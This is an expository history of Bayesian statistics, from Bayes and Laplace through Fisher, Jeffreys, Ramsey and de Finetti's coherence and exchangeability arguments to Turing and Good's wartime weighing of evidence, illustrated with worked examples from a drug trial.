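# The Bayesian revival of Good, Savage and de Finetti, and how Monte Carlo methods made it practical

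## Bayes' theorem and how it lost favour, 1763–1945

Bayesian statistics is a way of drawing conclusions from data in which every unknown quantity has a probability distribution. The statistician starts with a distribution that describes knowledge or belief before the data arrive, then uses Bayes' theorem, a rule of elementary probability, to update it with the data. The theorem dates from the eighteenth century. Under the name "inverse probability", this was the usual way to infer causes from data for well over a century, but most statisticians abandoned it in the 1920s and 1930s. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, the British mathematician and wartime codebreaker I. J. Good, and the American statistician Leonard Savage did most to revive it in the middle of the twentieth century. They treated probability as a person's degree of belief. Their arguments were in place by the early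 1960s, but nobody could do the calculations for most realistic problems until statisticians learned, mainly between 1978 and 1990, to do them by random sampling on a computer.

### The theorem, with one example

Suppose that exactly one of several hypotheses H₁, H₂, … is true. Each has a *prior* probability P(Hᵢ), its probability before anyone sees the data D. Under each hypothesis the data also have some probability P(D | Hᵢ), where the bar means "given". Regarded as a function of the hypothesis, with the data held fixed, this second quantity is the *likelihood*. Bayes' theorem combines them:

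P(Hᵢ | D) = P(D | Hᵢ) P(Hᵢ) / Σⱼ P(D | Hⱼ) P(Hⱼ)

The left-hand side is the *posterior* probability of the hypothesis. The sum in the denominator is the *normalizing constant*, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

Suppose doctors try a drug on ten patients and seven recover. Suppose also that the chance of recovery can only be 0.5 or 0.8, and that both values are equally probable beforehand. The probability of exactly seven recoveries is 0.117 if the chance is 0.5 and 0.201 if it is 0.8, so the posterior probability that the chance is 0.8 is 0.201 / (0.117 + 0.201), or 0.63.

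Normally, of course, the chance of recovery could be anything between 0 and 1. Call it θ. The prior is now a density p(θ), a curve whose area over any interval is the probability that θ lies there, and the sum turns into an integral:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / ∫ p(D | θ) p(θ) dθ

A uniform prior on θ has a constant density of 1. The likelihood of seven recoveries in ten is 120 θ⁷(1 − θ)³, where 120 is the number of orders in which the seven recoveries and three failures could occur. The area under the product of prior and likelihood is 1/11, and dividing by this area gives the posterior density, 1320 θ⁷(1 − θ)³. This is the Beta(8, 4) distribution, whose mean is 8/12, or 2/3, slightly below the observed 7/10.

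Everything we might want to know about the drug is now an integral over that curve. The probability that θ exceeds one half is the area to the right of one half, 0.887. The mean, which is also the probability that the next patient recovers, is the integral of θ times the density. Decisions use integrals too. If the loss from reporting an estimate a is (a − θ)², the expected loss is the integral of (a − θ)² times the density, which is smallest at a = 2/3, where it equals 0.017. In *Computing Bayes*, Martin, Frazier and Robert (2022) write nearly all such questions in the form ∫ g(θ) p(θ | D) dθ, where only the function g changes. They add that the integral usually has no formula. Often the normalizing constant has none either, and a model with fifty unknowns needs an integral over fifty dimensions.

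### Bayes' table and Price's arithmetic

Bayesian methods have involved difficult integrals from the start. Thomas Bayes was an English nonconformist minister who died in 1761. His friend Richard Price found an essay among his papers, edited it, and read it to the Royal Society on 23 December 1763. In *The True Title of Bayes's Essay*, Stigler (2013) argues that Price almost surely took up the essay to use against the philosopher David Hume on a question of theology.

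In *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*, Bayes sought the chance that an unknown probability θ lies between two specified limits, given how often the event has happened and failed. He imagined someone throwing a ball onto a level table, where it is equally likely to rest on any equal part of the surface. A line through its resting place fixes θ. The person then throws a second ball n times, and each throw that lands on a given side of the line counts as a success. The uniform prior for θ therefore follows from the physical setup.

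Bayes still had to justify a uniform prior for events that did not involve the table. Price reported that Bayes had first assumed this prior outright, then worried that others might not find it reasonable. In a note, the scholium, Bayes instead argued that a person who knows nothing about an event has no reason to expect one number of successes in n trials more than another. On the table, every count from 0 to n has the same probability, 1/(n + 1), which gives the 1/11 above. Bayes therefore treated the unknown event as if the table had produced it.

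Bayes's answer was an area under the curve between the two limits. When either count is small, one can expand the curve into a few terms and integrate each exactly. Price's appendix applies this to a lottery. A listener hears 100 blanks and 10 prizes drawn and guesses that the ratio of blanks to prizes lies between 9 to 1 and 11 to 1; the chance of being right is 0.2506. Although the problem had only one unknown, Price wrote that the exact series would take "immense labour" for 1,000 blanks and 100 prizes. He used an approximate rule instead, widened the interval a little, and printed 0.7953 and 0.9405 as lower and upper limits for the answer. A computer gives about 0.705, which is below both. Price conceded that the approximate rules gave looser limits than one could wish, and he was still adding to them in December 1764, in *A Demonstration of the Second Rule in the Essay*.

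### Inverse probability and the flat prior

Pierre-Simon Laplace reached the method independently in 1774. Stigler (1986), in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, calls Laplace's paper the first widely read presentation of the method. Laplace took the posterior to be proportional to the likelihood, which amounts to a uniform prior, and found an approximation to the integrals that works well for large samples. Nineteenth-century writers named the method inverse probability because it goes from effects back to causes.

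The logicians George Boole and John Venn were early critics of inverse probability, attacking its treatment of ignorance. But Fienberg (2006), in *When Did Bayesian Inference Become "Bayesian"?*, finds that it still dominated in practice, largely because nobody had a systematic alternative. Zabell (1989), in *R. A. Fisher on the History of Inverse Probability*, finds that it kept its theoretical respectability until the 1920s. Near the end of its dominance, the Harvard mathematician Julian Coolidge remarked that statisticians used Bayes' formula "with a sigh, as the only thing available under the circumstances" (quoted in Zabell, 2022, *Fisher, Bayes, and Predictive Inference*).

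The flat prior made them sigh. Someone who knows nothing about θ also knows nothing about θ², the chance that two given patients would both recover, so a flat prior on either could express that ignorance. But the two priors give different probabilities to the same event. If the prior is flat in θ, the probability that θ is below 1/2 is one half. If it is flat in θ², the probability is one quarter, because θ is below 1/2 exactly when θ² is below 1/4. The choice also affects the conclusions drawn from the ten patients: a prior flat in θ² gives a Beta(9, 4) posterior, which raises the mean from 0.667 to 0.692 and the probability that θ exceeds one half from 0.887 to 0.927. The German physiologist Johannes von Kries had an example from physics. A prior flat in the weight of a unit volume of a substance is not flat in the volume of a unit weight.

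The choice between these priors makes little numerical difference in large samples. Making the prior flat in θ² has the same effect as adding one recovery, so with 700 recoveries in 1,000 the two posterior means agree to three decimal places. The objection is still serious in principle, because the uniform prior was supposed to follow from ignorance alone. *R. A. Fisher on Bayes and Bayes' Theorem* (Aldrich, 2008), reporting the work of two later commentators, notes that Bayes' scholium contains a partial reply. Bayes took ignorance to mean that all counts of successes are equally probable. A prior flat in θ² does not meet this condition, since it makes ten recoveries in ten eleven times as probable as none. This argument defends the flat prior for a proportion, but not for von Kries's weights and volumes, where there is no count to be ignorant about.

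### What Fisher, Neyman and Egon Pearson offered instead

The English statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher learned inverse probability as a student and, as he later admitted, used it in his first paper in 1912. By 1925 he was writing that it "must be wholly rejected". In a 1917 study, Karl Pearson, then the leading figure in English statistics, and his co-authors accused Fisher of assuming a flat prior. Pearson later refused to print Fisher's reply. Zabell thinks that this sharpened Fisher's tone, though Fisher objected to inverse probability on principle.

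In *Inverse Probability*, Fisher (1930) argued that it was a mistake to substitute a constant for an unknown prior, a choice "just as arbitrary as any other could be". He accepted Bayes' theorem when the unknown had itself been drawn at random from a population of known composition. He thought inverse probability had lasted so long because its critics had offered no alternative.

Fisher's replacement began with the likelihood alone. The value that makes the data most probable, 7/10 for the drug, does not depend on the scale, since anyone working with θ² gets 0.49. But likelihood only ranks single values. Areas under its curve have no meaning, so it cannot give the probability that θ lies in a range. For that Fisher used a second method, the "fiducial" argument, which he illustrated with a correlation of 0.99 computed from four pairs of observations. If the true correlation were 0.765, a sample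 value above 0.99 would occur once in twenty samples, so 0.765 is the lower bound for this sample. If the bound is calculated in the same way for every sample, whatever its correlation, the true correlation will fall below it in 5 per cent of cases, and the calculation needs no prior.

Jerzy Neyman, a Polish statistician, and Egon Pearson, Karl's son, thought Fisher's work on tests lacked mathematical detail and built a fuller theory. Two tools came out of all this:

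- In a *significance test*, the statistician works out how often data at least as far from a hypothesis as those observed would occur if the hypothesis were true, and counts a small frequency as evidence against it. If θ is one half, seven or more recoveries in ten occur 17 per cent of the time, well above the customary 5 per cent, so the hypothesis stands.
- A *confidence interval* is a range computed by a procedure that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95 per cent. For seven recoveries in ten, a standard procedure gives 0.35 to 0.93.

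The 95 per cent describes how the procedure performs over many uses, not the probability that θ lies between 0.35 and 0.93. The Beta(8, 4) posterior does give a 95 per cent probability that θ lies between 0.39 and 0.89, but only for someone who accepts the prior. Methods judged by their errors in repeated samples are now called *frequentist*. Fisher fought Neyman and Pearson bitterly, but according to Fienberg a mixture of their approaches soon displaced inverse probability.

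### Frequency, logic and belief

The quarrel over methods rested on a disagreement about what probability is. Fisher took it to be a frequency, the share of a usually infinite population that has some property. On that definition, the drug's θ is a fixed number, and the probability that it exceeds one half is undefined unless the drug itself was drawn at random from a population of drugs.

In his *Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes took probability to be a logical relation, the degree of belief that the evidence makes rational. Two people with the same evidence should therefore arrive at the same probability, though Keynes did not think a probability always had a numerical value. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey criticized this view in 1926, and he and de Finetti each developed a *personal* interpretation, in which a probability is a particular person's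 degree of belief. On their view, two reasonable people can look at the same trial and start from different priors.

The θ² argument is strongest against the logical reading, which needs one correct prior for a state of ignorance. On the personal reading, a prior flat in θ and a prior flat in θ² are two different opinions, and a person may hold either. Frequentists rarely have a prior to defend.

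### Jeffreys's standard priors

Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge geophysicist, tried to supply one. He had worked on reasonable belief in scientific theories since 1919, at first with the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch, and had argued with Fisher in print in the early 1930s, though neither conceded. His *Theory of Probability* (1939) was the main defence of the Bayesian method between the wars. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (Robert, Chopin and Rousseau, 2008), a chapter-by-chapter review, credits him with a general recipe for priors but finds the book obscure and mathematically loose.

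The rule makes the prior proportional to √I(θ), where I(θ), the Fisher information, measures how sharply the distribution of the data changes as θ changes. For a fixed number of trials this gives a prior proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), and seven recoveries in ten then give a posterior mean of 0.68. When someone switches from θ to θ², the information is multiplied by the square of the factor that converts one scale into the other, so its square root is multiplied by the factor itself, exactly as a density must be. People who apply the rule to θ therefore reach the same conclusions as people who apply it to θ², which answers the objection about scales.

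For measurements with several unknown means and a common unknown spread, Jeffreys found the results of his rule for choosing priors unacceptable and used a different prior. Several of his priors also have infinite total area, so strictly they are not probability distributions.

Flat priors also never make a general law such as "all crows are black" reasonably probable, an objection that *Comment on "Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited"* (2010) traces to the philosopher C. D. Broad. With a uniform prior on the number of black crows among 1,000, and 100 crows seen, all black, the probability that every crow is black is only 101/1001, about one tenth. Jeffreys solved this by setting aside a lump of prior probability for the law itself, and he used the same device to build a significance test. If half the prior is placed on θ being exactly one half and the rest is spread evenly,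 seven recoveries in ten raise the probability of exactly one half slightly, from 0.5 to 0.56.

Jeffreys described priors as reflecting earlier information, but Robert and colleagues observe that in his worked examples he always derived the prior from the statistical model, never from an investigator's beliefs. On the personal view, a doctor who had watched three similar drugs fail would start with a low opinion of a new one. Jeffreys's standard prior would not reflect that experience. Jeffreys also said little about decisions, which Savage would later make central.

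Taking the prior from the model also has the odd result that the prior depends on how the experiment was planned. Suppose the doctors had planned to stop at the seventh recovery, and the tenth patient was the seventh to recover. The results are still seven recoveries and three failures, but the information formula differs, and the posterior mean drops from 0.68 to 0.67. The statistician Dennis Lindley, who attended Jeffreys's lectures in 1946–47 with about five others, thought this kind of dependence a mistake. Jeffreys regarded a chance as something real, and Lindley (2009), in a comment on the same article, objects that ignorance of a real thing should not depend on how one plans to study it. Lindley thought this error left the way open for de Finetti and Savage.

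## De Finetti: probability as betting odds, 1926–1937

Anyone who takes probability to be a person's degree of belief has to explain how to measure belief and why beliefs should obey the rules from which Bayes' theorem follows. Frank Ramsey answered both questions in "Truth and Probability", an essay he read to the Moral Sciences Club in Cambridge in 1926. Bruno de Finetti, working in Italy and unaware of Ramsey's work, reached much the same answers and began to publish them in 1930. He also proved a theorem about repeated events that had no counterpart in Ramsey's work and gave statisticians a way to use probability as degree of belief.

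### Ramsey's measure of belief

Ramsey wanted to measure belief by what people do rather than by how strongly they feel it, because the things we are surest of often come with no feeling at all. In one of his examples, a traveller at a crossroads thinks one road is right but is not certain, and could cross the fields to ask someone. The more doubtful the traveller is, the further it is worth walking to ask. If taking the wrong road would waste an hour, and the traveller would spend at most 12 minutes on asking, the traveller is acting as if there were one chance in five of being wrong, so the degree of belief in the chosen road is 0.8.

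The usual way to measure a person's belief was to offer bets and see what odds they would take. Ramsey thought this sound in principle but inexact, since an extra pound is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, and some people like or dislike betting. He therefore began by measuring how much the person values different prizes. His method starts from a proposition the person does not care about in itself, such as a coin landing heads. If the person prefers one prize to another but does not mind which goes with heads and which with tails, their degree of belief in heads is one half. Ramsey then used gambles on that coin to find which differences in value between prizes are equal, and so gave every prize a number. Other beliefs can be measured using these numbers. For example, if someone is indifferent between a sure prize worth 6 and a gamble worth 10 if it rains and 0 otherwise, their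 degree of belief in rain is 0.6.

Ramsey showed that degrees of belief found in this way obey the laws of probability. He remarked that a person whose beliefs broke those laws "could have a book made against him by a cunning better" and would then lose whatever happened. A book here is a bookmaker's set of bets, and later writers called one that is certain to win a *Dutch book*. Ramsey did not develop the remark. He died in January 1930, aged 26, and the essay came out in 1931. Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability*, finds only one anticipation of Ramsey's definition, in the French mathematician Émile Borel's 1924 review of Keynes.

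### One price for buying and selling

In 1935, while working as an actuary in Trieste, de Finetti gave a series of lectures at the Institut Henri Poincaré in Paris. They appeared in 1937 as "La prévision: ses lois logiques, ses sources subjectives" ("Foresight: its logical laws, its subjective sources"), which brought together the mathematics and philosophy he had until then mostly published separately.

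De Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the price they would name for a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. The person must name a single price, and an opponent then decides whether they buy or sell at that price, and how many tickets. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, compare this to two children sharing a cake, where one cuts and the other chooses. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.25 would gladly buy a $100 ticket on it for $10, but if they name $10 they may have to sell at that price, so the safe price is $25.

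De Finetti asked only that the prices be *coherent*, meaning that no opponent could choose a set of tickets on which the person loses in every outcome. Suppose someone prices the ticket on rain tomorrow at 0.60 and the ticket on no rain at 0.50. The opponent sells the person both for 1.10. Exactly one of the tickets will pay 1, so the person loses 0.10 whether or not it rains. If the prices were 0.50 and 0.40, the opponent would instead buy both for 0.90, and the person would owe 1 and again lose 0.10. To be coherent, the two prices must add up to 1.

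The argument works for any list of events of which exactly one must happen. An opponent who buys one ticket on each event pays the sum of the prices and is certain to collect 1, so the opponent is sure to profit if the sum is below 1. If the sum is above 1, the opponent is sure to profit by selling the tickets instead. A price also cannot be negative, because the person would be paying someone to take a ticket that can only bring its owner money. If no price is negative and the prices sum to 1, no opponent can be sure to profit. The average of the opponent's gains over the outcomes, weighted by the person's own prices, is zero however many tickets the opponent buys or sells, so the gains cannot all be positive.

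Additivity follows in the same way. Suppose the person's prices are 0.20 for light rain, 0.30 for heavy rain, and 0.60 for rain of either kind. The opponent sells the person the "either kind" ticket for 0.60 and buys the other two for a total of 0.50. If it rains, the person collects on the "either kind" ticket and pays the same amount to the opponent on one of the others, so the person loses 0.10 whether or not it rains. Given the other two prices, the only coherent price for "either kind" is 0.50.

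For Bayes' theorem de Finetti also needed conditional probabilities, which he defined by bets that can be called off. A ticket on "rain in the afternoon, given a cloudy morning" pays 1 if the morning is cloudy and rain follows, pays nothing if the morning is cloudy and the afternoon dry, and returns its price if the morning is clear. Suppose the person's price for "cloudy" is 0.50 and for "cloudy, then rain" 0.20, but the price for the conditional ticket is 0.60. The opponent then arranges these three transactions:

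| The person's gain | Cloudy, then rain | Cloudy, then dry | Clear morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the conditional ticket at 0.60 | +0.40 | −0.60 | 0 |
| Sells a ticket on "cloudy, then rain" at 0.20 | −0.80 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Buys six tenths of a ticket on "cloudy" for 0.30 | +0.30 | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Total | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The loss disappears only if the conditional price times the price for "cloudy" equals the price for "cloudy, then rain", which makes the conditional price 0.40. In symbols, with A for rain and B for cloudy, P(A | B) P(B) = P(A and B). Exchanging A and B gives P(B | A) P(A) = P(A and B), and setting the two products equal gives Bayes' theorem.

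All these bets are made today, however, so they tie today's price for rain given cloud to today's other prices but leave open what the person should charge for the rain ticket tomorrow, after seeing the clouds. The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out this gap in 1967. It matters because Bayesian statisticians use the theorem to change their minds. David Lewis later found a bet that covers this case. Suppose the opponent knows that the person's price for rain given cloud is 0.40 today, but that the person will price rain at 0.60 after a cloudy morning. The opponent buys the conditional ticket now and, if the morning is cloudy, sells the rain ticket back at the higher price. That earns 0.20 if the morning is cloudy, and a small side bet against cloud guarantees a gain either way. The opponent has to foresee the change in price, so the method doesn't work against a person who is surprised into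 rethinking the whole problem.

De Finetti also rejected the rule that probabilities must add up across infinitely many mutually exclusive events. In a lottery on all the whole numbers, he accepted pricing every ticket at zero while being certain that one of them would win. No finite set of tickets produces a sure loss, but an opponent who could buy every ticket at once would pay nothing and collect 1. Pawitan and Lee mention a 1999 proof by Williamson that coherence extends to infinite sums if only a finite amount of money changes hands, but they do not think it matters much.

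### Exchangeable events

Coherence allows many different opinions, including that each new patient has a probability of recovery of one half, whatever happened to the others. Someone who holds this opinion regards the patients as independent trials with a known chance of recovery, so seven recoveries among the first ten don't change the probability for the eleventh. Statisticians avoided this by treating the chance as fixed but unknown. De Finetti could not do the same because he held that a probability is somebody's belief, and an unknown probability would then be a belief unknown to the person who holds it.

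He started instead from a judgement about the patients themselves. A series of yes-or-no events is *exchangeable* for a person who thinks the order of the results makes no difference to their probability. (In 1937 he called such events "equivalent"; the term "exchangeable" came later.) Two recoveries followed by a failure must be as probable as a failure followed by two recoveries, and likewise for longer runs. Anyone who sees no reason to distinguish one patient from another, or earlier patients from later ones, will judge their results exchangeable.

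De Finetti proved that if a person regards a series as exchangeable, and the series could be continued without end, then there is exactly one distribution F on the numbers from 0 to 1 for which

P(s successes and f failures, in a given order) = ∫ θˢ(1 − θ)ᶠ dF(θ)

The integrand is the probability of that run in independent trials with chance θ. So the person's opinions are the same as if someone had drawn θ from F and then carried out independent trials with that chance. The series is a *mixture* of independent trials, and F, the mixing distribution, serves as a prior.

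If F is uniform, the probability of two successes and then a failure is ∫ θ²(1 − θ) dθ = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. The other two orders give the same integral. Two successes in three therefore have probability 3/12, or one quarter, in all. To predict the next event, divide the probability of the run with one more success by the probability of the run so far. For s successes in n trials,

∫ θˢ⁺¹(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ dθ / ∫ θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ dθ = (s + 1)/(n + 2)

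After two successes and a failure, the probability of another success is 3/5. After the drug trial's seven recoveries in ten, the probability of another recovery is 8/12, or two thirds, the same as Bayes' theorem gave with a flat prior.

An urn can give the same probabilities without an unknown chance. It starts with one white and one black ball, and each ball drawn at random is put back with another of the same colour. The probability of white, white, black is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and the probability of black, white, white is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. After n draws, s of them white, the urn holds n + 2 balls, of which s + 1 are white, so the probability that the next ball is white is again (s + 1)/(n + 2). Although no chance θ was fixed at the start, a person betting on this urn will quote the same price for every ticket as a person betting on a coin of unknown bias with a uniform prior.

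To see why the theorem holds, suppose 1,000 exchangeable events include r successes. All arrangements of those successes are equally probable, so the first three results behave like three balls drawn without replacement from an urn of 1,000 in which r are marked "success". Removing three balls hardly alters the proportions, so the draws are very nearly independent trials, each with chance r/1,000 of success. The person does not know r and therefore averages over its possible values. As the series grows, the approximation becomes exact and the person's distribution for the proportion of successes becomes F.

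The prior is therefore an opinion about the proportion of successes in a very long series, which one could in principle observe. This makes Bayes' scholium look rather modern. In it, Bayes judged every count of successes from 0 to n equally probable, and for an exchangeable series that judgement, made for every n, forces F to be uniform. A person who finds the judgement wrong for a particular drug can say so without arguing about whether ignorance should mean a prior that is flat in θ or in θ².

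De Finetti could also explain why different people end up agreeing. A sceptical doctor might start with a mixing distribution equivalent to the uniform one plus eight imaginary failures, which gives a prediction of (s + 1)/(n + 10). After seven recoveries in ten, this doctor gives the next patient a 0.40 probability of recovery, while the doctor with the uniform distribution gives 0.67. After 700 in 1,000, they give 0.694 and 0.700. For de Finetti, the doctors had come to hold similar opinions, as people will if they agree on exchangeability and neither has ruled out the relevant proportions in advance. A frequentist would say that both had found the drug's true chance.

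De Finetti held this view all his life. Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part V)*, a blog post, reprints part of his 1974 preface to the English edition of *Theory of Probability*, where he traced his basic ideas to his high school years. The post's title comes from that preface, in which he classed objective probability with the ether and witches. Ramsey had been milder, and accepted that physicists and statisticians might mean frequencies when they spoke of probability. De Finetti's theorem shows that a statistician can do without objective chances, but it does not show that there are none. A physicist who believes that a radium atom has a real chance of decaying can read F as an opinion about that chance and use the same formulas.

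### Is a sure loss a mistake?

Most people never meet the opponent in this story, and could decline to bet if they did. Ramsey answered that we can seldom avoid betting. Whenever we go to the station, "we are betting that a train will really run", and if we doubted it enough we would stay at home. His answer is convincing for beliefs we act on, but weaker for an opinion about, say, the cause of an ancient war. For opinions like that, de Finetti had to suppose that somebody forces the person to name a price.

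A forced price can also be more exact than the belief behind it. Pawitan and Lee list precision among the idealizations of the game. Someone may be willing to buy the rain ticket at 0.50 but sell it only at 0.60, and to buy the "no rain" ticket at 0.40 but sell it only at 0.50. The buying prices add up to 0.90, but no opponent can exploit them, because the person will not sell at those prices. The exact laws of probability therefore depend on the rule that buying and selling prices are equal. People who reject the rule get a theory of upper and lower probabilities, which is workable but is not the theory Bayesian statisticians mostly use.

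Betting prices can also differ from beliefs when the stakes are large. A householder who faces one chance in a thousand of losing a £100,000 house to fire may sensibly pay £120 for insurance. As a betting price, £120 implies a probability of 0.0012, although the householder's belief is 0.001. The extra £20 buys protection from ruin. In a footnote to the 1964 English translation, de Finetti wrote that he had known of the problem and had preferred to assume small stakes rather than build a more complicated theory. The argument for the probability laws holds under that assumption. But according to Pawitan and Lee, the assumption also leaves the argument too weak to support Bayesian statistics as a whole, where the losses from a wrong decision can be of any size or shape. Ramsey's scale of value was better suited to that purpose, and Savage later returned to deriving probability and value together.

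Philosophers have worried more about what a sure loss proves, since being exploitable is a misfortune but does not obviously make a belief wrong. Ramsey thought the real fault of incoherent people was that their choices would depend on how the options were presented. The two rain tickets together amount to a payment of 1, so a person who would give 1.10 for the pair but only 1 for a plain payment of 1 values the same thing at two prices, whether or not a bookmaker exploits the inconsistency.

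This is the best reading of the argument, but it assumes that a pair of tickets is worth the sum of their separate values. Someone could reject that assumption without contradiction. There are good reasons to reject it when the stakes are large, as the householder's case shows, but it is hard to think of any when the stakes are a few pence. The Dutch book argument is about as strong as the case for this assumption.

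### Penalties in place of an opponent

In his 1964 footnote, de Finetti admitted another weakness, that the opponent may know more than the person who sets the price. The person may also set a price that differs from their belief. Suppose they give rain a probability of 0.25 but expect the opponent to give it 0.60. If they set the price at 0.50, they can expect the opponent to buy and, by their own estimate, will gain an average of 0.25 a ticket. Pawitan and Lee observe that the price reveals the person's belief only if the person cannot count on the opponent to have a different opinion.

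From the 1960s de Finetti therefore favoured a *scoring rule*, which has no opponent. The person states a number q for an event and pays a penalty of (1 − q)² if it happens and q² if it does not. If the person's real degree of belief is p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The person cannot change the second term, and the first is smallest when q = p, so the person does best by being honest. Meteorologists had been scoring forecasts by this rule since 1950, when Glenn Brier proposed it.

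Incoherence is a disadvantage here as well. The person who says 0.60 for rain and 0.50 for no rain gets a total penalty of 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41 if it rains and 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61 if it stays dry. With 0.55 and 0.45, the penalties would be 0.405 and 0.605, which are smaller in both cases. De Finetti proved that for any incoherent set of numbers, there is a coherent set with a smaller total penalty in every outcome, and that no set of numbers has a smaller total penalty than a coherent set in every outcome.

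That result also bears on the complaint that a sure loss is only a practical fault. If the penalty measures how far a belief lies from the truth, the incoherent person is further from the truth than necessary whatever happens, even if no bet is made. The philosopher James Joyce defended the probability laws on these grounds in 1998. The argument requires a reason for measuring distance by squares. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen and the penalty is the plain difference between the stated number and the result. A person who gives each event a probability of one third receives a total penalty of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3 in every case. A person who gives all three a probability of zero, even though one must happen, receives a penalty of only 1. Under squared penalties, unlike plain differences, people minimize their expected penalty by stating their actual beliefs. That is a good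 enough reason for a forecaster to use squares, but a less obvious one for someone who wants to know what makes a belief accurate.

### Short series, and series with a pattern

The exchangeability theorem assumes an infinite sequence, but every real series is finite. Suppose both balls are drawn from an urn containing one white and one black. The two possible orders each have probability one half, so the pair is exchangeable. But it can't be represented as a mixture of independent trials. Two whites are impossible, which would require θ always to be 0, and two blacks are impossible, which would require θ always to be 1. No distribution F satisfies both conditions. In a mixture, an early success either raises the probability of a later one or leaves it unchanged, whereas drawing without replacement lowers it.

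In *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980), Persi Diaconis and David Freedman calculated how much this matters. They showed that the distribution of the first k events in an exchangeable series of length n lies within 2ck/n of some mixture of independent trials, where c is the number of possible results of each event. For yes-or-no events the bound is 4k/n. If the ten patients in the drug trial are the first of 1,000 whom the doctors regard as exchangeable, treating them as a mixture changes the probability of any outcome by at most 0.04. For the two balls the bound is 4, which is useless because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The bound also exceeds 1 for a survey of 400 people in a town of 1,000.

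When the number of possible results is infinite, as with exact measurements, Diaconis and Freedman obtained k(k − 1)/n instead, and they gave examples to show that neither rate can be improved. According to *A Third Information-Theoretic Approach* (2023), Diaconis had earlier proved the yes-or-no case by geometry, treating the exchangeable distributions as a convex region. *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis, 2024) adds two theorems for events with any kind of result. They use a different measure of distance, and their bounds do not grow with the number of possible results. The infinite theorem is therefore a harmless simplification when the sample is small compared with the population it might have come from. For a large sample from a small population, the statistician can use the urn without replacement, which represents any finite exchangeable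 series exactly.

Bayes' theorem cannot correct a mistaken judgement of exchangeability. Suppose successes and failures alternate strictly for 100 trials. Most people would by then be nearly certain of the next result. A person who began with exchangeability and a uniform F has seen 50 successes in 100, and gives the next success a probability of 51/102, or one half. However long the alternation continues, the probability will stay at or near one half, because the person assumed at the start that order does not matter. De Finetti knew that exchangeability was often too strong an assumption, and in 1938 he published a weaker condition, partial exchangeability, for events that fall into distinct kinds, such as the recoveries of men and of women. Later statisticians built hierarchical models on such judgements. Someone must still decide which differences might matter before seeing the data,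 and coherence does not prevent a bad decision.

### Few readers in English

By 1937, de Finetti had an account of what a prior is and an argument for Bayes' theorem that did not depend on a rule for representing ignorance. English-speaking statisticians took almost no notice. The obvious reason is that they would have had to read him in other languages. Fienberg places the main work in a series of Italian papers, and "La prévision" was available only in French until 1964. A 1950 conference at Berkeley gave de Finetti a chance to present his ideas in English. Neyman edited the proceedings, which included *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability* (de Finetti, 1951). De Finetti opens the paper by recalling how long the rival theories had seemed to be in "hopeless conflict".

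Language cannot be the whole explanation, since Ramsey wrote in English and statisticians ignored him too. His essay came out in a volume on logic and the foundations of mathematics, where few of them would have looked, and they were not seeking such ideas anyway. In *A Conversation with Seymour Geisser* (Christensen and Johnson, 2007), Geisser recalled that his statistics teachers in graduate school at North Carolina in the early 1950s thought Bayesian theory "had died in the last century". Fisher, Neyman and Pearson had given working statisticians tests and intervals that they could readily apply to data, while de Finetti offered them a reason to reconsider their methods but hardly any new procedures.

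Almost two decades passed before Savage built on de Finetti's work. Good had essentially finished a book on personal probability in 1947 without having heard of de Finetti.

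## Turing and Good: weighing evidence, 1940–1959

Jack Good learned Bayesian methods from the mathematician Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the headquarters of Britain's wartime codebreakers. Good had just finished a doctorate in pure mathematics at Cambridge and had read Keynes and some Jeffreys, but he had no training in statistics. According to *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023), he arrived on 27 May 1941 and spent two years in the section that attacked German naval ciphers, at first under Turing. The section used Bayes' theorem daily, with pencil and paper, at a time when most academic statisticians had given it up.

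### Odds, factors and decibans

Turing explained the method in a paper for newcomers, *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (Turing, 2015), which stayed secret until 2012. He worked with odds instead of probabilities. The odds on a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.2 means odds of 1/4, or 4 to 1 against. For a hypothesis H, its negation H̄ and evidence E, Bayes' theorem becomes

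P(H | E) / P(H̄ | E) = [P(H) / P(H̄)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | H̄)]

The posterior odds on a hypothesis H equal the prior odds times the ratio of the probability of the evidence given H to its probability given the alternative, H̄. Turing called this ratio the "factor", and statisticians now call it the *Bayes factor*. The normalizing constant is the same for H and H̄, so it cancels.

In Turing's example, with figures he admitted were invented, one man in five dies of heart failure. The prior odds that a particular dead man did so are therefore 1/4. Three facts about him then come to light:

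| Evidence | Probability if heart failure | Probability if another cause | Bayes factor | Decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He died in bed | 2/3 | 1/4 | 2.67 | +4.3 |
| His father died of heart failure | 2/5 | 1/6 | 2.4 | +3.8 |
| His bedroom was on the ground floor | 1/2 | 1/20 | 10 | +10.0 |

If the facts are independent under each hypothesis, the factors multiply to 64, and the odds rise from 1/4 to 16. A codebreaker might have thousands of factors to multiply, so Turing added their logarithms instead. The logarithm of the Bayes factor is called the *weight of evidence*. In base 10 its unit is the *ban*, and a tenth of a ban is a *deciban*. The three facts contribute about 18 decibans and the prior odds of 1/4 contribute about −6, for a total of about 12, which again corresponds to odds of 16.

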